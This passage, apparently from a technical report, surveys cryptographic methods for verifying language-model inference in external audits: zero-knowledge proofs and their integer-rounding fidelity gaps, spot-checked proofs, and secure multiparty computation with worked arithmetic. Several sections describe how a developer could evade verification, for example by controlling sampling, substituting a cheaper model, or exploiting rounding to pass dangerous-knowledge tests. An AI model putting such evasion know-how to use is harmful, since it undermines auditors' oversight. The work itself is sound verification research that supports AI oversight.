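| System | Processor | Text proved together | Picoseconds per parameter and token |
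|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 2024 | A100 | 1 × 2,048 tokens | 30.2 |
| zkLLMPoT, 2026 (estimate) | A100 | 1 × 512 tokens | 19.7 |
| Attestable, 2026 | H100 | 1 × 16,000 or 4 × 4,000 tokens | 0.61 or 0.42 |
| FlashProve, 2026 | H100 | 24 × 1,024 tokens | 0.56 (active parameters only) |
| Sable, 2026 (no zero knowledge) | RTX PRO 6000 | 4,096 to 16,384 tokens | 0.47 to 0.75 |

FlashProve's figure is 54 times lower than zkLLM's. Better hardware explains only a small part of this. An H100 has about three times the A100's peak speed in matrix arithmetic and about twice its memory bandwidth, so other differences account for a factor of roughly 18 to 27. The estimate for zkLLMPoT supports this, since it also assumes an A100, keeps zkLLM's large field and elliptic-curve commitments, and is only 1.5 times lower than zkLLM's figure. FlashProve and Sable, the two systems below one picosecond whose designs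 are public, both use small fields and hashes.

Some of the remaining factor comes from the way Anthropic ran the test. With a single request, FlashProve takes 3.6 picoseconds, only 8.5 times less than zkLLM, which also proved one text at a time. The mixture of experts probably explains why a single request is less efficient. A prompt of 1,024 tokens, spread over 128 experts, gives each expert only a handful of tokens, yet the prover has to load and process most of the model's weights. With 24 prompts, many more tokens share that work. Sable stays below one picosecond without a large batch on Qwen2.5-32B, which uses all its parameters for every token. FlashProve also benefits from its shorter texts, because attention then makes up less of the work.

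The speedup is even larger on Llama 4 Maverick itself. Constantin reports that the only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve takes about a minute for a single request of that length, and nine seconds when the request is batched with others.

Most developers do not publish the size of their best models, so the computing time needed for their proofs is uncertain. At FlashProve's rate per active parameter, a model that used 100 billion parameters for each token would take about 57 seconds of H100 time for a window of 1,024 tokens, or 16 hours for the 1,000-question test. Ten H100s could do that in under two hours. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes it as increasingly plausible that proofs for frontier models will keep pace with ordinary use in the coming years. Audits don't need proofs that fast, because the developer can prove the answers after the test.

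## Sable: how far the proved model departs from the original

FlashProve's proofs concern an integer model whose top token differs from the original's at up to 9.4% of positions. Some gap is hard to avoid because floating-point results vary from run to run. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that replies vary even at a temperature of 0, where a language model always picks its most likely token, both on commercial services and on a user's own machine. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing only the type of graphics processor can change the replies.

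An exact proof covers an integer model that rounds differently from the original and is therefore a different model. Solberg describes in detail how Sable, the proof system for open-weight models, converts the original, and measures the resulting loss of accuracy.

### How Sable makes a model exact

Sable stores the inputs to most matrix products as 8-bit integers from −127 to 127. Each row of activations, the intermediate numbers in a forward pass, shares one power of two as its scale. If a row contains 300, −50 and 1,000, Sable divides by 8, the smallest power of two that brings 1,000 into range, and rounds the results to 38, −6 and 125. These stand for 304, −48 and 1,000. Each column of a weight matrix likewise shares one power of two. Because the powers of two stay outside the sum, the hardware can add the products exactly and in any order. It then restores the scale with one shift and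 rounds once.

One very large number makes the rest of its row lose precision. If the 1,000 were 20,000, the row would need a factor of 256, and 300 and −50 would become 1 and 0. Language models produce such outliers, so Sable first applies a fixed random rotation to the activations. Rotating the pair (100, 0) by 45 degrees gives about (71, 71), so neither number stands out. A matching change to the weights cancels the rotation, so this step alone would not change the model's output.

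In each row of attention scores, Sable subtracts the highest score from every score. It then looks up the exponential of each difference in a table of about 8 million whole numbers from 0 to 1,024. A score that is 0.5 below the highest gets 621, because *e*^(−0.5) × 1,024 is about 621.1. A score more than about 7.6 below gets 0, so that position has no effect in the integer model, while it would have a tiny share in the original. Another table supplies the reciprocal of the row's total, which turns the division in softmax into a multiplication. Every step in Sable has exactly one acceptable result, whereas zkLLM's proof allows slightly different softmax values.

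Choosing the next token also requires fixed rules. At a temperature of 0, the model picks the token with the highest score, or the one that comes first in the vocabulary if there is a tie. At higher temperatures, it draws at random among the likely tokens, and a developer who controlled the draw could pick a convenient reply. Sable therefore derives the random numbers from a hash of the prompt, the weight commitment, the settings and a number that the client supplies. Suppose three tokens have sampling weights of 4,096, 2,048 and 1,024, a total of 7,168. The hash yields a position from 0 to 7,167. Positions up to 4,095 select the first token, those from 4,096 to 6,143 the second, and the rest the third. The proof also covers the rule for when a reply ends, so a developer cannot cut a reply short.

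A developer can still refuse to answer until the auditor's number happens to produce a reply the developer likes, so the auditor should count refusals. The developer might also claim that the integer function had no defined result, which happens when certain intermediate values leave their permitted range. Solberg found no such case in 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text or in 160 sequences chosen to cause problems. Anyone can check the claim by running the function, but only if the model is open.

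Sable proves a run of Qwen2.5-32B on 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one RTX PRO 6000 graphics processor, which costs about 6.4 cents at public rental prices. A text of 16,384 tokens takes 398 seconds and costs 28 cents. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the integer model, and about 90 times as long as running a standard 8-bit version on 4,096 tokens. The proof for 4,096 tokens is 135 MiB, and a single processor core can check it in 19 seconds. Sable does not hide the weights, but its accuracy results are useful for closed models too, because hiding the weights would not require changing the rounding.

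### Three measures of the gap

*Bits Under ZK-LLM* defines the fidelity error of an integer model *M*_Q as its average difference from the original *M*:

*δ* = E[*d*(*M*(*x*), *M*_Q(*x*))], for inputs *x* drawn from a distribution *D*

The auditor has to choose both *d*, the measure of difference, and *D*, the kind of text. Solberg's results for three models show how much the choice of *d* matters:

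| Model | Same top token as the original | Increase in perplexity | MMLU score, original and integer | GSM8K score, original and integer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86.3% | 8.3% | 83.2% and 81.8% | 88.6% and 88.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.4% | 6.6% | 81.8% and 80.4% | 93.9% and 92.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 88.7% | 1.9% | 79.6% and 78.0% | 92.7% and 91.4% |

The first two measures use WikiText-2, a collection of encyclopedia articles. MMLU has 14,042 multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and GSM8K has 1,319 school mathematics problems that the model solves in writing. On both Qwen3 models, the integer version scores within 1.6 points of the original on MMLU and 1.7 on GSM8K. An 8.3% rise in perplexity means the integer model assigns about 8% less probability to the actual next token on average.

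Many companies already serve compressed models, which also differ from their originals. Two common 8-bit versions of Qwen2.5-32B change the top token at 4.5% and 6.1% of positions and raise perplexity by 0.7% and 1.6%. Sable's proved model differs from its original more than either of these versions does.

The share of tokens that differ overstates how much test scores change. Qwen2.5-32B and its integer version choose different tokens at 13.7% of positions in WikiText-2, but the share of correct predictions falls only from 62.0% to 60.4%, because the other differences cancel out or involve two wrong tokens. Multiple-choice tests are even less sensitive when the model is sure of its answers. On a sample of MMLU questions, Qwen2.5-32B typically gave its chosen answer about 4,000 times the probability of the runner-up, a difference of 8.3 in their logits. Rounding shifted that difference by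 about 2. The Qwen3 models were less certain, with typical differences of 5.6 and 5.8, so rounding errors of the same size changed more of their answers.

Whole replies match less often than the 86.3% rate for single tokens. If each token had an independent 86.3% chance of matching, a 20-token reply would match completely about 5% of the time (0.863²⁰). FlashProve's disagreement rates of 6.8% and 9.4% would give 24% and 14%. Errors are not independent, because they are most likely where the model's top tokens have similar probabilities. Replies in which one token is clearly the most probable at each step will therefore match more often. But after the first mismatch, the two models are continuing different texts. A proved transcript is therefore reliable evidence of what the integer model wrote, but much weaker evidence of what the original model would have written.

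Different wording often leads to the same answer, which is why GSM8K scores fall so little even though each solution is a long chain of tokens. The integer model scored only 1.7 points lower than the original, but its behaviour changed much more. Qwen3-32B was trained both to answer directly and to reason aloud first. On GSM8K, the original began by reasoning aloud in 92 of its 1,319 answers, or 7%, and the integer model did so in 527, or 40%. An auditor who used the integer model to estimate how often the original reasons aloud would therefore get 40% instead of 7%. FlashProve's fidelity is harder to judge in this respect, because Anthropic reports how often the top token differs but, according to Solberg, gives no benchmark results.

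### Where the precision is lost

The table for softmax causes almost none of Sable's loss, although it looks like the crudest part of the system. When Solberg replaced it with precise arithmetic in Qwen2.5-32B, perplexity did not improve. Storing the queries and keys in 12 bits instead of 8 removed 37% of the perplexity gap. The queries and keys determine the attention scores, and softmax turns an error in a score into a proportional error in how much attention a position gets. In Qwen3-32B, the largest loss came from rounding the input to the last matrix of the feed-forward block.

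More precision would make Sable slower because of its small field. With 12-bit queries and keys, the scores could reach about a billion, far beyond the range of the exponential table. Solberg estimates that the extra steps would increase proving time by 30% for 4,096 tokens and 68% for 16,384. In the Qwen3 models, however, dividing the available precision better between queries and keys removed 23% and 53% of the gap without affecting the proof's size or speed. FlashProve's 64-bit field can hold larger values, which may partly explain why its integer model disagrees with the original less often, although the two systems ran different models.

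*Bits Under ZK-LLM* tested rounding on nine models, from GPT-2 to the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-30B-A3B. With 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations, perplexity rose by no more than about 20%. With 16-bit weights and 8-bit activations, it rose more than tenfold in most models, and most needed at least 12 or 14 bits for activations. Sable can use 8-bit activations probably because it sets a new power-of-two scale for every row and spreads out the large values. The study mostly used a single scale for a whole set of activations, fixed before testing.

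Lookup tables could degrade a model even more. With 65,536 entries per table, the small models worked almost normally, but perplexity rose more than 1,100-fold for Llama 3.1 8B and about 1,500-fold for Qwen2.5-7B. A model with such a large increase in perplexity produces nonsense, but a proof system could still prove every step of the computation that produced it.

The main cause was the inverse square root in the normalization step. At one such step in Qwen2.5-7B, the inputs ranged from 0 to about 65,461, so neighbouring table entries were about 1 apart. Two-thirds of the inputs were so small that they used the entry for zero. A table with 16.8 million entries reduced the spacing to 0.004 and restored nearly all the lost quality. No other function needed a table that large. Sable can use a small table because it first scales each input by a power of four, so small inputs keep as many significant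 digits as large ones. For instance, to find the square root of 1,000,000, it can write the number as 4² × 62,500, take the root of 62,500, which is 250, and multiply by 2² to get 1,000.

An auditor should not readily accept low precision as necessary to keep proving time practical. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM*, proving GPT-2 took between 103 and 105 seconds whether the tables for the activation function and the exponential had 256 entries or 65,536. The time rose to 266 seconds only when both tables grew to 16.8 million entries. Changing the weights or activations between 8 and 16 bits also made little difference. Higher precision slows proving mainly when the tables get very large or the numbers no longer fit in the field.

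### Systems that change the model for speed

Some designers change the model on purpose to make it easier to prove. *TeleSparse*, by Maheri, Haddadi and Davidson, removes individual weights from image classifiers and adjusts the rest so that the proof can use smaller lookup tables. This cuts proving time and memory by roughly half or more and lowers accuracy by about 1%. Removing a weight changes the model more than rounding it does, and average accuracy does not show which images the new model gets wrong.

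Such changes are even more common in systems that keep the questions secret. Das and colleagues classified the 62 private-inference systems in their survey by how faithfully they run the model. Only 7 run it exactly, while 40 approximate it, for example by replacing softmax with a polynomial, and 14 modify its structure. These differences make the published speeds hard to compare. Of the 395 pairs of systems that ran a similar kind of model, 118 differed in how faithfully they ran it. In 17 of the 62 papers, the reported improvement came mainly from a change of this kind or a lighter task rather than a better protocol, so an auditor should check whether a reported speedup involved changing the model.

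### What an auditor can ask for

The developer could serve the integer model to its customers, so that the tested model and the product are the same function. Solberg wrote a serving program for Sable's integer models and tried it on 32 simultaneous requests, each with a prompt of 4,096 tokens and a reply of 512. The program produced 213 tokens per second in total, against 366 for an 8-bit version of Qwen2.5-32B and 196 for the 16-bit original. The developer would lose some speed compared with the 8-bit version, and would also lose a point or two on benchmarks. Serving the integer model is the best solution when the auditor needs to rely on exact transcripts, or is looking for behaviour so rare that no test could measure how rounding affects it.

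A developer that won't do this can measure the gap on the behaviour under audit. Both models answer the auditor's questions, and the auditor counts those on which only one model succeeds. In Solberg's GSM8K test of Qwen3-32B, the original alone solved 54 problems and the integer model alone solved 31. The difference is 23 of the test's 1,319 problems, or 1.7%. Its standard error is √(54 + 31) / 1,319, or about 0.7 points, so the true gap is probably between 0.4 and 3.1 points.

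Rounding usually makes a model less capable, so a proved score tends to understate what the original can do. This is harmless when a developer wants to show that its model is good at mathematics, but it favours the developer in a test of dangerous knowledge, where a low score counts as a pass. If the limit were 20% and the measured gap between the two models' scores could be as large as 3 points, the auditor should accept a proved score of no more than 17%. In tests of refusals or bias, rounding could move the score in either direction.

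With closed weights, only the developer can run the original model, and no proof covers that run. The auditor can get some independent evidence by sending the same questions to the public service and comparing its answers with the proved ones. It should send each question at least twice, because the floating-point model will sometimes give different answers to the same question, and only disagreement beyond that level can count as a gap between the original and the proved model. The comparison also has to use the audit's own questions, since results on encyclopedia articles are weak evidence of how a model responds to dangerous requests. Even good average agreement does not rule out a model that someone has built to behave differently after rounding.

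The remaining option is to prove the floating-point computation itself. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* estimates that doing this directly for the weight matrices in one layer of Qwen2.5-14B would take 34 hours for one token, over 1,200 times as long as the 95 seconds for the integer version. All 48 layers would take 67 days. Song avoids most of that work by checking that each operation in the ordinary run stayed within a permitted rounding error.

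## Spot-checked proofs: lower cost for a weaker guarantee

Song also saves work by proving only a random sample of the operations, as do several other recent systems. The developer runs the model, records the intermediate values and commits to the whole record. A random draw then selects a few pieces, which the developer opens or proves. Because the commitment is binding, the developer can't repair a bad piece after learning it is in the sample. An error outside the sample goes unnoticed, so the guarantee is weaker than that of a complete proof.

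### How many checks are enough

As with OATH's sample of customer records, if a fraction *s* of the work is wrong, *k* random checks all miss the errors with probability (1 − *s*)^*k*. When half the work is wrong, ten checks miss the errors about once in a thousand times, and 105 checks miss them with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵. But when only one piece in 1,000 is wrong, 105 checks miss the errors 90% of the time.

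A probability as low as 2⁻¹⁰⁵ is useful because the developer may make repeated attempts. If the sample comes from a hash of the developer's own commitment, as in the Fiat–Shamir transformation, the developer can make a new commitment and get a new sample. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ such attempts over the life of a service, which leaves a total risk of about 2⁻⁴¹. If only a tenth of the work is wrong, the same assurance takes 691 checks, because 0.9⁶⁹¹ is about 2⁻¹⁰⁵. The required number of checks does not depend on the size of the model.

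Fewer checks are enough if the auditor supplies the random number after receiving the commitment. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) found that a new attempt on GPT-2 took 12.5 milliseconds, so a system that checks only a few pieces needs randomness from outside. The auditor must also accept only one commitment per question and have a rule for developers who refuse to continue.

Many complete proofs also rely on random checks, but they first encode the data, for example with a Reed–Solomon code, so that even a small error is easy to find. Spot-checking systems sample the computation itself, so they can easily miss an error that affects only a small part of it. Lim and Yong point out that a stronger proof for each piece doesn't help if the piece containing the error is never selected.

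### Opening one path through the network

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, by Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, describes an audit that uses random checks instead of zero-knowledge proofs. The auditor picks one of the model's output numbers at random. The developer opens that number, the numbers in the previous layer that feed into it, and the weights that connect them. The auditor recalculates the output number, then randomly picks one of the numbers that feed into it and repeats the check, layer by layer, back to the model's input. Checking isolated numbers would work less well, because the differences between two models appear mostly in the later layers.

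For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, committing to the record took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took 12.4 milliseconds. On the same machine, zkLLM needed 388 seconds to prove a run and 2.4 seconds to check it. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because the committed tables have 64 rows, which suggests a text of 64 tokens, while Sun and colleagues timed zkLLM on 2,048 tokens. The new proof is also larger, at about 3.4 megabytes compared with zkLLM's 183 kilobytes.

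The method relies on a statistical assumption called trace separation: if two models give substantially different outputs, their intermediate values must also differ substantially. Anchuri and colleagues tested this on two image classifiers, one trained to tell dogs from cats and the other dogs from squirrels. They followed 176,100 random paths on pictures of dogs, and the two models differed measurably on every path. They also compared Llama 2 with its chat version, which has very similar weights. The average difference rose from 0.013 in the first layer to 0.267 in the last. Attempts to forge a record for the chat model failed on all of about 3.5 million paths. These results are encouraging but cover only a few models and forgery methods, and no theorem supports the assumption. The researchers leave compressed models, whose rounding errors could make forgery easier, for future work.

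The design sets no fixed limit on how much of the work may be wrong. If one number in a layer of *N* numbers is wrong, checking one path finds it with a probability of at most 1/*N*, which is about 0.02% for a layer of 4,096 numbers. A developer that runs a different model would change far more than one number, but the paper leaves protection against arbitrary cheating on language models as an open problem.

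The auditor sees every opened weight and intermediate value, and weights make up about half of each proof. A developer that keeps its weights secret could therefore allow only a few such audits. Anchuri and colleagues suggest proving the checks along the path in zero knowledge, which should still take much less work than proving the whole run.

### Proving whole chunks of a run

Lim and Yong divide a run of the model into chunks, roughly two per layer. The developer commits to the values at every boundary between chunks, then uses a modified version of DeepProve to prove a few randomly chosen chunks in full. The developer also always proves the first and last chunks, which tie the committed values to the question and the answer.

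They tested several sample sizes on a single run of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. The run had 47 chunks, 45 of which were available for random selection. The last two columns follow from the sample sizes:

| Random chunks proved | Time to commit and prove | Proof size | Chance of finding 1 bad chunk | Chance of finding any of 22 bad chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63 seconds | 0.07 MiB | 0% | 0% |
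| 2 | 159 seconds | 1.25 MiB | 4% | 74% |
| 5 | 277 seconds | 1.77 MiB | 11% | 97% |
| 10 | 325 seconds | 5.08 MiB | 22% | 99.96% |
| 45 | 1,256 seconds | 25.98 MiB | 100% | 100% |

Proving five random chunks takes 22% of the time of a complete proof. The auditor is then almost certain to detect an error that affects half the chunks, but has only an 11% chance of detecting one that affects a single chunk. For errors this small, sampling therefore gives a lower chance of detection per unit of proving time than a complete proof.

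The largest test was one run of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, on a server with two terabytes of memory. Committing to all 163 chunks and proving five of them took 21 minutes, and checking the proofs took 46 seconds. Three of the five were chosen at random from 161 candidates, so a single bad chunk among the candidates had a 1.9% chance of being selected. If one such chunk were bad in every run, detecting the error with 95% probability would take 160 independent audits. Each audit would be slow, because the integer model took 13.5 hours to run on a text limited to eight tokens.

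One proof can also cover several requests, since most of the proving work depends on the weights and not on the length of the text. Lim and Yong covered twelve short requests with one proof in 182 seconds, while separate proofs would have taken an estimated 1,188 seconds. But all twelve share one random sample, so they do not count as twelve independent audits.

The system hides neither the weights nor the intermediate values. Its proofs cover an integer version of the model, which for TinyLlama chose the same token as the original at about 85% of positions. Nobody has measured the agreement for the 70-billion-parameter version. Both researchers work for TrueOpen, a company that plans to use the protocol commercially, and they generated the system's setup parameters themselves. A real audit would need parameters that the developer could not have manipulated.

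*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) adds the missing secrecy. The developer makes a separate zero-knowledge proof for each layer and links the proofs with hiding commitments to the values passed between layers. An auditor who checks every layer gets a complete guarantee, while one who checks only some learns nothing about errors confined to the others. An auditor who checks only some layers must choose them after the developer has made the commitments.

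Wang also suggests prioritizing the layers where small changes affect the output most. Across three models, checking half the layers this way covered an average of about ten percentage points more of the model's total sensitivity than checking a random half. However, a developer who knew the priorities would know which layers the auditor was likely to skip. The measurements are for small networks. Proving one complete layer with vectors of 128 numbers took 94 seconds on an ordinary processor. A layer of GPT-2, which uses vectors of 768 numbers, is projected to take 68 seconds on a graphics processor.

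### Checking a floating-point run within rounding bounds

Song's proof distinguishes rounding differences from wrong results by recalculating each sampled operation from the inputs that the serving software recorded. It also works out how far rounding could have moved the result, and the recorded result must lie within that distance of the recalculated one. Because every calculation starts from recorded inputs, the permitted errors don't accumulate from layer to layer.

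The permitted error has to depend on the sizes of the numbers involved. Storing a number in bf16, a common 16-bit format, can change it by about 0.4%. If an operation adds 1,000 and −999, errors of that size in both could move the result by about 8, although the correct answer is 1. A limit of 0.4% of the result would then reject an honest run, so Song bases the limit on the sum of the terms' absolute values, which here is 1,999.

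In tests on Qwen3-0.6B, a 600-million-parameter model, these limits were tight enough to detect a compressed copy. When Song replaced the weights with a simulated 8-bit version, the largest errors in the affected operations were typically 55 to 312 times the limit, and with a simulated 4-bit version they were typically 293 to 2,126 times the limit.

Honest runs can also fail if the developer uses the wrong settings. PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks, can store some partial sums in 16 bits by default. With this setting, honest results for Qwen3-0.6B exceeded the limits by a factor of up to 31. Turning it off and calculating the final token scores in 32 bits reduced serving speed by 1 to 3%. Recording the intermediate values reduced it by a further 1 to 13% in tests on a 4-billion-parameter model.

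Song draws separate samples from the work of reading the prompt, the work of writing the reply, and the choices of tokens. A single sample could miss errors in a short reply to a long prompt, because few of the checks would fall on the reply. If the prompt has 10,000 tokens and the reply 500, writing the reply is only about 5% of the work. The default is 105 checks per sample, or 315 in total.

With these settings, the formal guarantee covers only runs in which at least half of the work or half of the token choices in one of the three groups are wrong. The checks would often detect errors in a smaller share too. A single attempt with errors in a tenth of the work would have about a 1 in 64,000 chance of passing 105 checks, but that would not protect against 2⁶⁴ attempts. Extending the guarantee to errors in a tenth of the work requires 2,073 checks in total and about 6.6 times as much proving.

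Errors within the rounding limits go undetected no matter how many checks the auditor makes. Lim and Yong cite a result by Or Zamir that, in specially constructed networks, small deviations in each layer can together determine the final output. Limiting the error in each operation therefore does not guarantee a limit on the error in the output.

The design hides the weights, the intermediate values, and any instructions or reasoning that the customer doesn't see. A proof with all 315 checks took 3,878 seconds for a run of 152 tokens on Qwen3-0.6B, about 1,000 times as long as the run. The faster version, which relies on a random number from outside, makes 153 checks and took 570 seconds including preparation, about 103 times as long as the run. Song has published only a six-check trial for a model with 4 billion parameters. The tests on a 30-billion-parameter model cover separate matrix products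 with visible weights.

Sampling has not yet made these proofs faster to produce than complete ones. FlashProve's complete proof takes 59 seconds for one 1,024-token text on a much larger model, although it uses different hardware and an integer model. Song's method should compare better as models grow, because the number of checks stays the same, but no complete test on a large model has confirmed this.

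### Which audits can rely on a sample

Spot checks work best for detecting that a developer has replaced the whole model with a cheaper one, because this changes almost every intermediate value. If 90% of the work is wrong, ten checks will all miss it only once in ten billion times. A developer that substitutes models to save money will probably do so for many customers, so the auditor can also check only a sample of replies. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a service that cheats on 10% of requests and a test that catches only 1% of the affected replies. Testing about 3,000 replies is enough to expose the service with 95% probability, even if it handles billions of requests a day. Complete proofs would catch every affected reply in the sample, so 29 replies would be enough.

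Sampling whole answers also works for a test score. Suppose a developer commits to a model and submits answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions, and the auditor then asks for complete proofs of 100 answers chosen at random. If 50 of the 1,000 answers did not come from the committed model, the chance that the sample includes none of them is less than 1%. If all 100 proofs pass, the auditor can be fairly confident that false answers have not changed the score by more than five percentage points. With FlashProve, the proofs would take about 18 minutes on one H100, compared with 2.6 hours for all 1,000.

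When one answer decides the outcome, the auditor needs a complete proof of that answer. For example, a developer might claim that its model refused a particular dangerous request. A few wrong operations near the end of the run could change the answer, and a spot check would probably miss them. A search for rare behaviour also needs a complete proof of every answer that matters. If one answer in 1,000 is false and the auditor checks 100, it will miss the false one 90% of the time. Lim and Yong's design lets an auditor start with a sample and later ask for the remaining chunks under the same commitments, provided the developer has kept the record of the run.

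## SIGMA and secure multiparty computation: secret questions put to a secret model

Secure multiparty computation (MPC) hides the auditor's questions from the developer, which neither a complete proof nor a spot check does. Researchers have used it to run conventional language models of up to 13 billion parameters. At that size, the fastest system takes about seven minutes and more than 400 gigabytes of data to process one question.

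### Why an auditor may want to hide the test

Bucknall and colleagues describe external evaluation as a mutual privacy problem, in which each side needs information the other wants to keep private. The auditor needs information about the model, while the developer needs to know that the auditor is keeping to the agreement and not, for example, trying to copy the model. The simplest way for the developer to check is to read the auditor's questions. Current practice favours the developer because audits are voluntary. A developer that dislikes an auditor's conditions can refuse the audit, so the auditor has little power to insist on keeping its questions private.

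The auditor may need to hide the scoring method too. If a developer knows that the auditor will count only the dangerous requests a filter catches, it can score well by setting the filter to block almost everything. MPC helps less here, because both parties have to know the function they are computing. To hide the scoring, the auditor has to receive the model's answers and score them privately, which reveals more about the model than a single total would.

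When tests are secret, the public cannot judge whether the questions are good, and the developer cannot help the auditors. After an early outside audit of one of its models, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an official body could accredit auditors, and that developers could tell auditors more about the model instead of watching the test. Auditors would sometimes have to rediscover what the developer already knew, but their independence may be worth the extra work.

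Bucknall and colleagues knew of no cryptographic work aimed at stopping a developer from logging an auditor's questions, but Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024) had already built a platform for private benchmarks in *TRUCE*, with MPC as one option. They cite an estimate that researchers had leaked 4.7 million test items from 263 benchmarks to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by testing those models through services that could reuse the data.

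In TRUCE's MPC option, the owner of the test and the owner of the model each run a machine, and they can limit the output to the model's accuracy. Rajore and colleagues timed this option on Lambada, a test of 5,153 passages in which a model predicts the next word. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters took 12.3 seconds per passage, compared with 0.053 seconds without protection. At that rate, the whole test takes 17.6 hours instead of less than five minutes, and the machines exchange about 199,000 gigabytes of data.

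### Multiplying two numbers that nobody may see

The parties can add secret-shared numbers without contacting each other, but multiplication is harder. If *x* = *x₀* + *x₁* and *y* = *y₀* + *y₁*, the product *xy* includes *x₀y₁* and *x₁y₀*, and neither party holds both factors of either term.

The usual solution is a multiplication triple, which consists of two random numbers *a* and *b* and their product *c*. Before the audit, both parties receive shares of all three, but neither learns the numbers themselves. To multiply *x* by *y*, they reveal the differences *α* = *x* − *a* and *β* = *y* − *b* and use the fact that

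*xy* = (*α* + *a*)(*β* + *b*) = *c* + *αb* + *βa* + *αβ*

Since both parties know *α* and *β*, each can work out its share of *αb* and *βa* alone. One of them also adds *αβ*.

For example, suppose that a question contains the number 7, the model multiplies it by a weight of 5, and the triple is (3, 4, 12). All calculations are modulo 101:

| | Value | Auditor's share | Developer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
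| *x* | 7 | 60 | 48 |
| *y* | 5 | 90 | 16 |
| *a* | 3 | 50 | 54 |
| *b* | 4 | 20 | 85 |
| *c* | 12 | 77 | 36 |
| *α* = *x* − *a* (revealed) | 4 | 10 | 95 |
| *β* = *y* − *b* (revealed) | 1 | 70 | 32 |
| *xy* | 35 | 9 | 26 |

The formula gives 12 + 16 + 3 + 4 = 35. The auditor calculates its share as 77 + 4 × 20 + 1 × 50 + 4 = 211, which is 9 modulo 101. The developer gets 36 + 4 × 85 + 1 × 54 = 430, which reduces to 26.

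The developer learns that *x* − *a* is 4, but *a* could be anything from 0 to 100, so *x* could be too. Each triple is safe to use only once. If the parties used the same *a* for another number *x′*, the developer could subtract one revealed difference from the other to get *x* − *x′*.

The same formula works when *A* and *B* are random matrices and *C* is their product, so the parties can multiply two matrices with one exchange of messages.

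### Why softmax and activations need many messages

To apply an activation function, the parties often have to compute whether a shared number is negative, without either of them learning the answer. Modulo 101, the numbers from 51 to 100 stand for negative values. If the auditor's share is 60, the number is 7 when the developer's share is 48 and −7 when it is 34. The sign depends on whether the sum of the two shares carries past certain limits. Protocols based on ordinary secret sharing compute the carry a few digits at a time, and each step requires an exchange of messages, called a round.

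Softmax requires many of these steps, and each can start only after the one before it finishes. To find the largest of 128 scores, the parties compare them in pairs, then compare the winners, and so on through seven levels. They then compute an exponential for every score, add the exponentials, take the reciprocal of the sum and multiply each exponential by it. A 40-layer model repeats this 40 times in a forward pass. On a link where a message takes 30 milliseconds to arrive, a thousand rounds add at least half a minute of waiting.

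### Function secret sharing

In *Sigma*, Gupta, Jawalkar and colleagues (2024) reduced this traffic with function secret sharing, which splits a function instead of a number. A third party called the dealer turns a function *g* into two keys, *g₀* and *g₁*. Neither key reveals *g*, but *g₀*(*x*) + *g₁*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) for every *x*. Each party can evaluate its own key without sending anything.

The parties can't feed *x* into their keys directly, because neither knows it. The dealer therefore picks a random mask *r* in advance, and the parties reveal only *x* + *r*. The keys encode a function that subtracts *r* and then performs the required step. Because the keys hide the function, they also hide *r*.

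For example, suppose the parties want to look up an entry in the public table (10, 20, 30, 40). The secret position is *x* = 2, counting from 0, and the mask is *r* = 3. The parties reveal *x* + *r* = 5, which is 1 modulo 4. The dealer has already given them shares, modulo 101, of the list (0, 0, 0, 1), which has its only 1 at position *r*. The auditor holds (12, 90, 41, 7) and the developer holds (89, 11, 60, 95).

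Both parties rearrange the table so that each position *j* holds the entry that would be correct if the mask were *j*. This gives (20, 10, 40, 30). Each party multiplies its list by the rearranged table, entry by entry, and adds up the results. The auditor gets 61 and the developer gets 70, which add up to 131, or 30 modulo 101. This is the correct entry, and neither party knows which entry they looked up.

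Function secret sharing compresses these lists. For a table with 65,536 entries, SIGMA's method needs a key of about 1,400 bits for each party instead of one bit per entry. Expanding the key takes a lot of computation, so SIGMA keeps its tables small. GELU, for instance, differs noticeably from ReLU only between −4 and 4, and the difference is the same on either side of zero, so a table of 256 differences is enough. For 50-bit numbers, an earlier method would have needed 2⁵⁰ entries. For exponentials, SIGMA splits the input into two parts and uses two tables of 256 entries, much as zkLLM does.

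As a result, a GELU takes five rounds on a graphics processor, and finding the largest of 128 scores takes 14. SIGMA ran small models 12 to 19 times faster than CrypTen, an earlier system that also uses a dealer and graphics processors. CrypTen is also less secure. After each multiplication, the parties restore the original scale by each cutting the last digits off their own share, and other researchers showed in 2023 that this shortcut does not meet the standard definition of security.

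SIGMA reduces communication between the parties but needs very large keys. In the CPU version, each GELU takes 58 bytes of messages and 1.43 kilobytes of keys, and the parties need fresh keys for every question. The dealer also knows every mask, so if it saw the messages it could work out the questions and the weights. Neither the auditor nor the developer can therefore be the dealer. They would have to find a dealer they both trust, or generate the keys together with a slower protocol.

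### SIGMA, PUMA and BumbleBee

PUMA has no dealer and divides the calculation among three parties, which must not collude. An audit using PUMA would need a third organisation to take part throughout, whereas SIGMA's dealer can leave once it has delivered the keys.

BumbleBee, by Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025), needs only the auditor and the developer. It uses homomorphic encryption for the matrix products and secret sharing for the rest. In the earlier example, the auditor would encrypt the 7 and send it. The developer would multiply it by 5 without decrypting it, subtract a random number such as 60, and send back the result, still encrypted. The auditor would decrypt it and get −25, which is 76 modulo 101. The auditor's 76 and the developer's 60 are shares of 35, ready for the next step. According to the abstract published by the IACR (2023), BumbleBee reduces communication for large matrix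 products by 80 to 90% compared with existing methods.

The figures for PUMA and BumbleBee below come from the survey by Das and colleagues. Each time covers one forward pass.

| System | Parties | Hardware or network | Model | Time | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
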